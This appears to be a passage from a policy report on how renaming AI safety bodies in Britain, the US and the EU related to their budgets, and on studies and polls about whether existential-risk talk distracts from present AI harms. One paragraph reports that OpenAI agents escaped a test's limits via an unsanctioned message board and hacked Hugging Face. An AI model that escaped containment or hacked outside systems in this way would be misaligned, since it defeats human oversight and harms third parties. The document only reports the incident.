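By then, Andy Burnham's new government had moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported in July 2026. Being close to the prime minister seemed to matter more than the institute's name at the end of November, when its directors sent Burnham the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) and he asked them to publish it. They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

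*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records Prime Minister Burnham telling a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that humans must always keep control. He wanted the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and asked the institute to draft international standards. The institute had dropped "safety" from its name, but it was now his main source of expertise on what he again called AI safety.

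### The American institute under three names

The US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST in the Commerce Department, began to change its vocabulary before its name. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a revised cooperation agreement. NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It had also removed work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin.

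The new instruction did not cost any university a grant, because American law does not let an agency pay outside partners through this kind of agreement. The agency used it to tell researchers which contributions it wanted. Some researchers had probably started to avoid the old terms already, since Trump had told agencies in January to review everything they had done under Biden's order.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre would assess foreign AI systems and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a list that included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons but not loss of control.

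The centre's publications followed the new list fairly closely. In late 2024 the old institute had worked with its British counterpart to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting that they were weaker than American ones and much easier to hijack. It kept testing American models too, but in 2026 it stopped publishing its reports.

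Congress has never given the centre much money. It provided up to $10 million for 2024, when the centre's name still included "safety", and up to $10 million again for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre therefore kept its appropriation after the name change. Public staffing figures are much harder to find for the centre than for the British institute, so how many people $10 million supported under each name can't be determined from them.

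In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on hiring technical experts.

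The centre might soon need a much larger budget. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that under Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the centre's director would receive reports of serious incidents, license the auditors of frontier developers and read the findings of their twice-yearly audits. The later FRONTIER Act gives similar work to a new under secretary. An agency with $10 million could hardly do this work well.

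By then CAISI was struggling to keep a director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's head, Arvind Raman, as acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money.

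Trump's renaming of AI in September gave the centre its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians would soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it money. ABC News reported that the centre's budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

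### Europe and the main research grants

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and to promote the use of AI. It planned for about 140 staff and a reported €46.5 million, mostly moved from existing programmes. One of the office's units is called "AI Safety", but the office does so much other work that its total budget is a poor measure of spending on large-scale risks.

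In 2025 the office advertised a contract worth about €9 million for outside help with testing models, divided into six lots. Four lots match the risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess, including loss of control. The fifth covers wider risks to society, and the sixth pays for testing software. The contract follows the Code closely, probably because the same officials were working on both.

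Research agencies also fund this field. ARIA committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which funds research into mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy created a $20 million programme on safe learning systems in 2023.

| Body or programme | Sum | Date | Status | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
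| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | 2023 | Promised | None at first; safety added within months |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | Allocated | "Risks posed by advanced AI" |
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned | The same |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | October 2026 | Promised, no period given | Risks from new AI systems |
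| UK biosecurity programme | £165 million | October 2026 | Promised | Biological threats |
| UK cyber programmes | £130 million | October 2026 | Promised | Cyberattacks |
| Alignment Project | £15 million, later about £27 million | 2025 and 2026 | Promised by several funders | AI that does not do what people intend |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024 | Promised | Unsafe behaviour by advanced AI |
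| US centre at NIST | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| US centre at NIST | $20 million a year | 2027 to 2032 | Proposed authorisation | The same |
| US NSF, safe learning systems | $20 million | 2023 | Promised with a private funder | Unsafe behaviour by learning systems |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | 2024 | Reported plan | "Systemic risk", among many other tasks |
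| EU testing contracts | About €9 million | 2025 | Advertised | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, wider risks to society |

The sums don't add up to anything useful, because some cover a single year and others several, and a few overlap.

### Did the words move the money?

If the wording of official texts directs resources, risks that lost their place in those texts should have lost money or staff and done worse than risks that kept their place. A proper test would need each institute's annual spending by type of risk, starting before the renaming. Those figures are not public for either institute, so only a rough comparison is possible.

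| Risk | Official wording from 2025 | Money and staff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | UK: left to other programmes. US: replaced by "ideological bias" | UK: very small sums named. US: NSF ended many related grants |
| Disinformation | UK: institute to avoid "freedom of speech". US: removed | UK: research on persuasion continued. US: NSF stopped funding work against it |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept in both countries | UK: £165 million for biological threats. US: no separate figure |
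| Cyberattacks | Kept in both countries | UK: £130 million. US: no total |
| Fraud and child abuse | UK: more prominent | UK: new team, no published budget |
| Loss of control | UK: missing from the press release, kept in the speech. US: missing from the renaming announcement | UK: new fund and more research. US: no separate figure |

"Bias" best fits the theory that vocabulary affects funding, and in the United States the link was sometimes almost mechanical. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that National Science Foundation staff were checking research projects against a list of words that included "bias" and "women". In April the foundation said it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if that research could be used to restrict protected speech. Over the following weeks it ended more than a thousand grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation.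 Few of those projects were mainly about AI, and courts later restored some of the grants. But a researcher who lost a grant after a keyword search would have reason to believe that vocabulary matters, even without a statistical test.

Loss of control was missing from the press release that announced Britain's new priorities, yet it had a dedicated research fund within six months. Biological and chemical weapons stayed in the American centre's mandate, but by November 2026 the centre still had no permanent head and had published no results. Spending on cyber risks is hard to judge because Order 14409 gave the NSA a central part in testing for them, and much of that agency's budget is secret. America may be spending far more on these risks than the centre's $10 million suggests.

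Elections explain many of the changes that seem to result from the new wording. Trump's victory changed both the official vocabulary and the people who decided what to fund, and officials who dislike research on discrimination will cut it whatever it is called. In Britain, Labour took over the Conservatives' institute after the 2024 election. It kept the chair and most of the research, and it kept the word "safety" for another seven months. Trump returned between that election and the renaming. Meyer thought Britain was falling into line with him, which is plausible, but Kyle could not have got his emphasis on loss of control from Washington.

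Budget cuts also mattered. In February 2025 Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees, which threatened any new institute, whatever its name. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Trump's science adviser told Congress in July 2026 that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion pledge is 500 times the centre's annual appropriation, so the government gave higher priority to using AI for science than to testing it for danger.

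More capable models gave British ministers a reason to act, whatever terms they used. Kyle cited models that answered chemistry and biology questions at PhD level. The institute had measured this itself, so its research had some influence on the government's language.

Britain's extra £120 million followed security incidents at AI companies in 2026, and that timing is the most useful evidence on why the money was added. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) records the chair of the Commons science committee questioning the AI minister about it on 4 September. The Treasury announced the money on 24 October, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked it to security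 incidents during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The October budget increase came five weeks before Burnham's warning about human control and the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, so neither can have caused it. The attack took place in the last full week of November, and he said AI had probably made it possible. The July hack could have caused the increase, and so could the new prime minister's priorities, since he had taken office that summer and moved the institute into his own department. The institute had been called the "AI Security Institute" for twenty months by then, and its budget had been flat for most of that time.

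## How the wording affects public and expert opinion

Critics of talk about existential risk worry that it diverts attention as well as money. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in its reply. Much of the dispute over official wording depends on whether talk of extinction makes people forget biased algorithms and deepfakes. If it does, a leader who warns of extinction is indirectly harming people today.

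### The distraction argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the claim into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment
   - technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
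   - political leaders aim their bills at AI that may exist one day
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does now.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with that harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. Each part of premise 1 makes two empirical claims, that the pattern exists and that talk of existential risk causes it. Premise 2 also rests on empirical claims, though it looks more like logic. It assumes that attention is limited and that one risk gains it at another's expense.

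Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of existential risk has increased AI funding, given executives more influence over policy, or drawn politicians away from present harms. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that. Executives also dominate policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually play risks down. Swoboda and colleagues cite California governor Gavin Newsom, who signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, as evidence that politicians still deal with present harms.

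The Newsom example is weaker now because he signed SB 53 a year after the veto. The paper also cites steady or growing interest in AI ethics, but that interest might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Critics would need to prove only the last of the four effects to show that legislators were distracted.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might be a priority for reducing present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the paper is not neutral, though it states the critics' argument fairly.

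### What alarming headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments in 2024. The experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

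Participants then rated possible outcomes in up to three ways. For capability, they rated "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. For likelihood, they answered a question about the next ten years that began "How likely do you believe it is". For impact, they answered "How significant would be the impact of each outcome, if it were to occur?"

The table shows how many points the existential headlines raised or lowered the average rating. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

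| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

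The fall of 0.42 in May is what the critics would have predicted, since a biased hiring program may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The result narrowly missed significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), but the fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. On balance, the evidence is against a strong effect on readers, at least straight after a single exposure. It doesn't rule out a gradual effect from years of such news.

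### Readers' concern and legislators' time

People can rate both kinds of risk highly on a survey, but a legislature has limited time and must choose between them. Suppose a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and moves four of them from discrimination to loss of control. Voters might be as worried about discrimination as before, and an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's would find no distraction, even though the committee had changed its priorities.

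The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but says they don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Bletchley's agenda for future work is a fair example, because it covered only frontier risks. The budget evidence supports the critics less, because the American administration that cut research on bias objected to the research itself.

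Nobody seems to have published a direct test. Such a test would count hearings, staff hours and bills on each kind of harm before and after officials began to talk about extinction, and compare the counts with those from a similar legislature where officials didn't.

### What experts know and what they fear

Specialists who are more familiar with AI safety vocabulary tend to be more concerned about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. One question was "How familiar are you with the following theoretical AI concepts?", with answers from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

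A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. The share was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It was 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

Experts who knew these terms were less relaxed about the danger:

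- Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", against 41% of the rest.
- Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", against 41% of the rest.
- Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". That is a weak link, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

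Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. It is just as plausible that the causation runs the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about scalable oversight.

The sample is also small and unusual. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied, perhaps those most interested in the subject. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field had taken part in. The safety researchers' published average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. None of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn AI off, because their average on the five-point scale was 1.29. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, excluding them would raise the 15% to roughly 21%, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

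Field also had participants read one of four passages, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, a *Wired* article that did not discuss existential risk. Their views did not change significantly. But only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a very large change.

The answers depended heavily on the sentence in which a term appeared. In the same survey, 77% agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, but a campaigner on either side could quote just one of them. One participant said the top misconception was that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI and "not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". This participant's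 own view is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

### Polls that change more than a word

To show that a term affects opinion, a pollster has to change only the term. Most of the available research also changes the subject or the policy.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

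This counts against the distraction argument, because a theme that people find less compelling than their jobs would not distract them much. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked of the 18 might persuade people who see it alone. The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups, and they tested whole messages, not the word "existential".

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by a group that supports regulation, comes closest to comparing "safety" with "security". When voters were asked about each proposal separately, 71% supported what the report labels "mandatory pre-release safety testing" and 59% supported what it labels "federal national-security testing". Support for the security version was 16 points lower among Democrats and 7 points lower among Republicans. The word "security"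 may have reduced support in both parties, but the proposals also differ in other ways, and some voters may have liked "mandatory" or disliked "federal".

In the same survey, support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative offered. An identically worded ban had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it was data centres with guardrails.

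Campaign groups also choose phrases that are hard to reject. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of adults see at least a 61% chance that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. According to the pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the poll surveyed 2,000 adults and ended less than three weeks before the institute published its statement against superintelligence. "Significant harm" could mean mass unemployment as easily as extinction, and specifying that proper safeguards are missing makes it hard to give an optimistic answer.

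Even "AI" means different things to different respondents. In 2025 Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", while Pew found that far more of them were concerned about AI than excited. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the Substack writer secondraven repeated one of the polls with 500 adults, asked what they had in mind, and concluded that the two questions had made people think of different technologies.

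One older experiment, in an American survey published in January 2019, changed only the term. People gave similar answers on the need for careful management whether the question used "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" (*Appendix C*). Those words are fairly neutral, though, and the result may not hold for "catastrophic" or "superintelligence". Differences between the graver terms may also be small, since Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides, including Bengio, use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" almost interchangeably.

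### Polls after the renaming

Few Americans preferred Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence". In the week he signed the order, a YouGov poll found that 9% preferred it and 53% thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term (Lawler, 2026, *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*). Two months later, EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reported CNN analyst Harry Enten's finding that people in all 50 states searched Google more often for the old term. These figures measure taste and habit, and someone who dislikes the new name could still feel calmer about the technology after hearing it.

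Lawler reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared the public backlash would hold AI back, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had begun calling data centres "super intelligence factories". The headline of eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) sums up the professional view of the rebranding, which is informed opinion rather than the result of a test. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October. The poll used the old name, so it can't show how the new one affects opinion.

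A pollster could test the effect of wording by asking half of a sample whether "artificial intelligence" is developing too fast and the other half whether "super intelligence" is. To detect a difference of five percentage points reliably, each half would need roughly 1,500 people, more than the AI Policy Institute's whole sample. The same design could compare "safety" with "security", or "catastrophic" with "existential". No public poll or experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used this design for any of these pairs.

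A test of how people respond to the new name, "Super Intelligence", might show that it makes them more afraid. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Some of those voters could take the new name to mean that companies have already built such AI.
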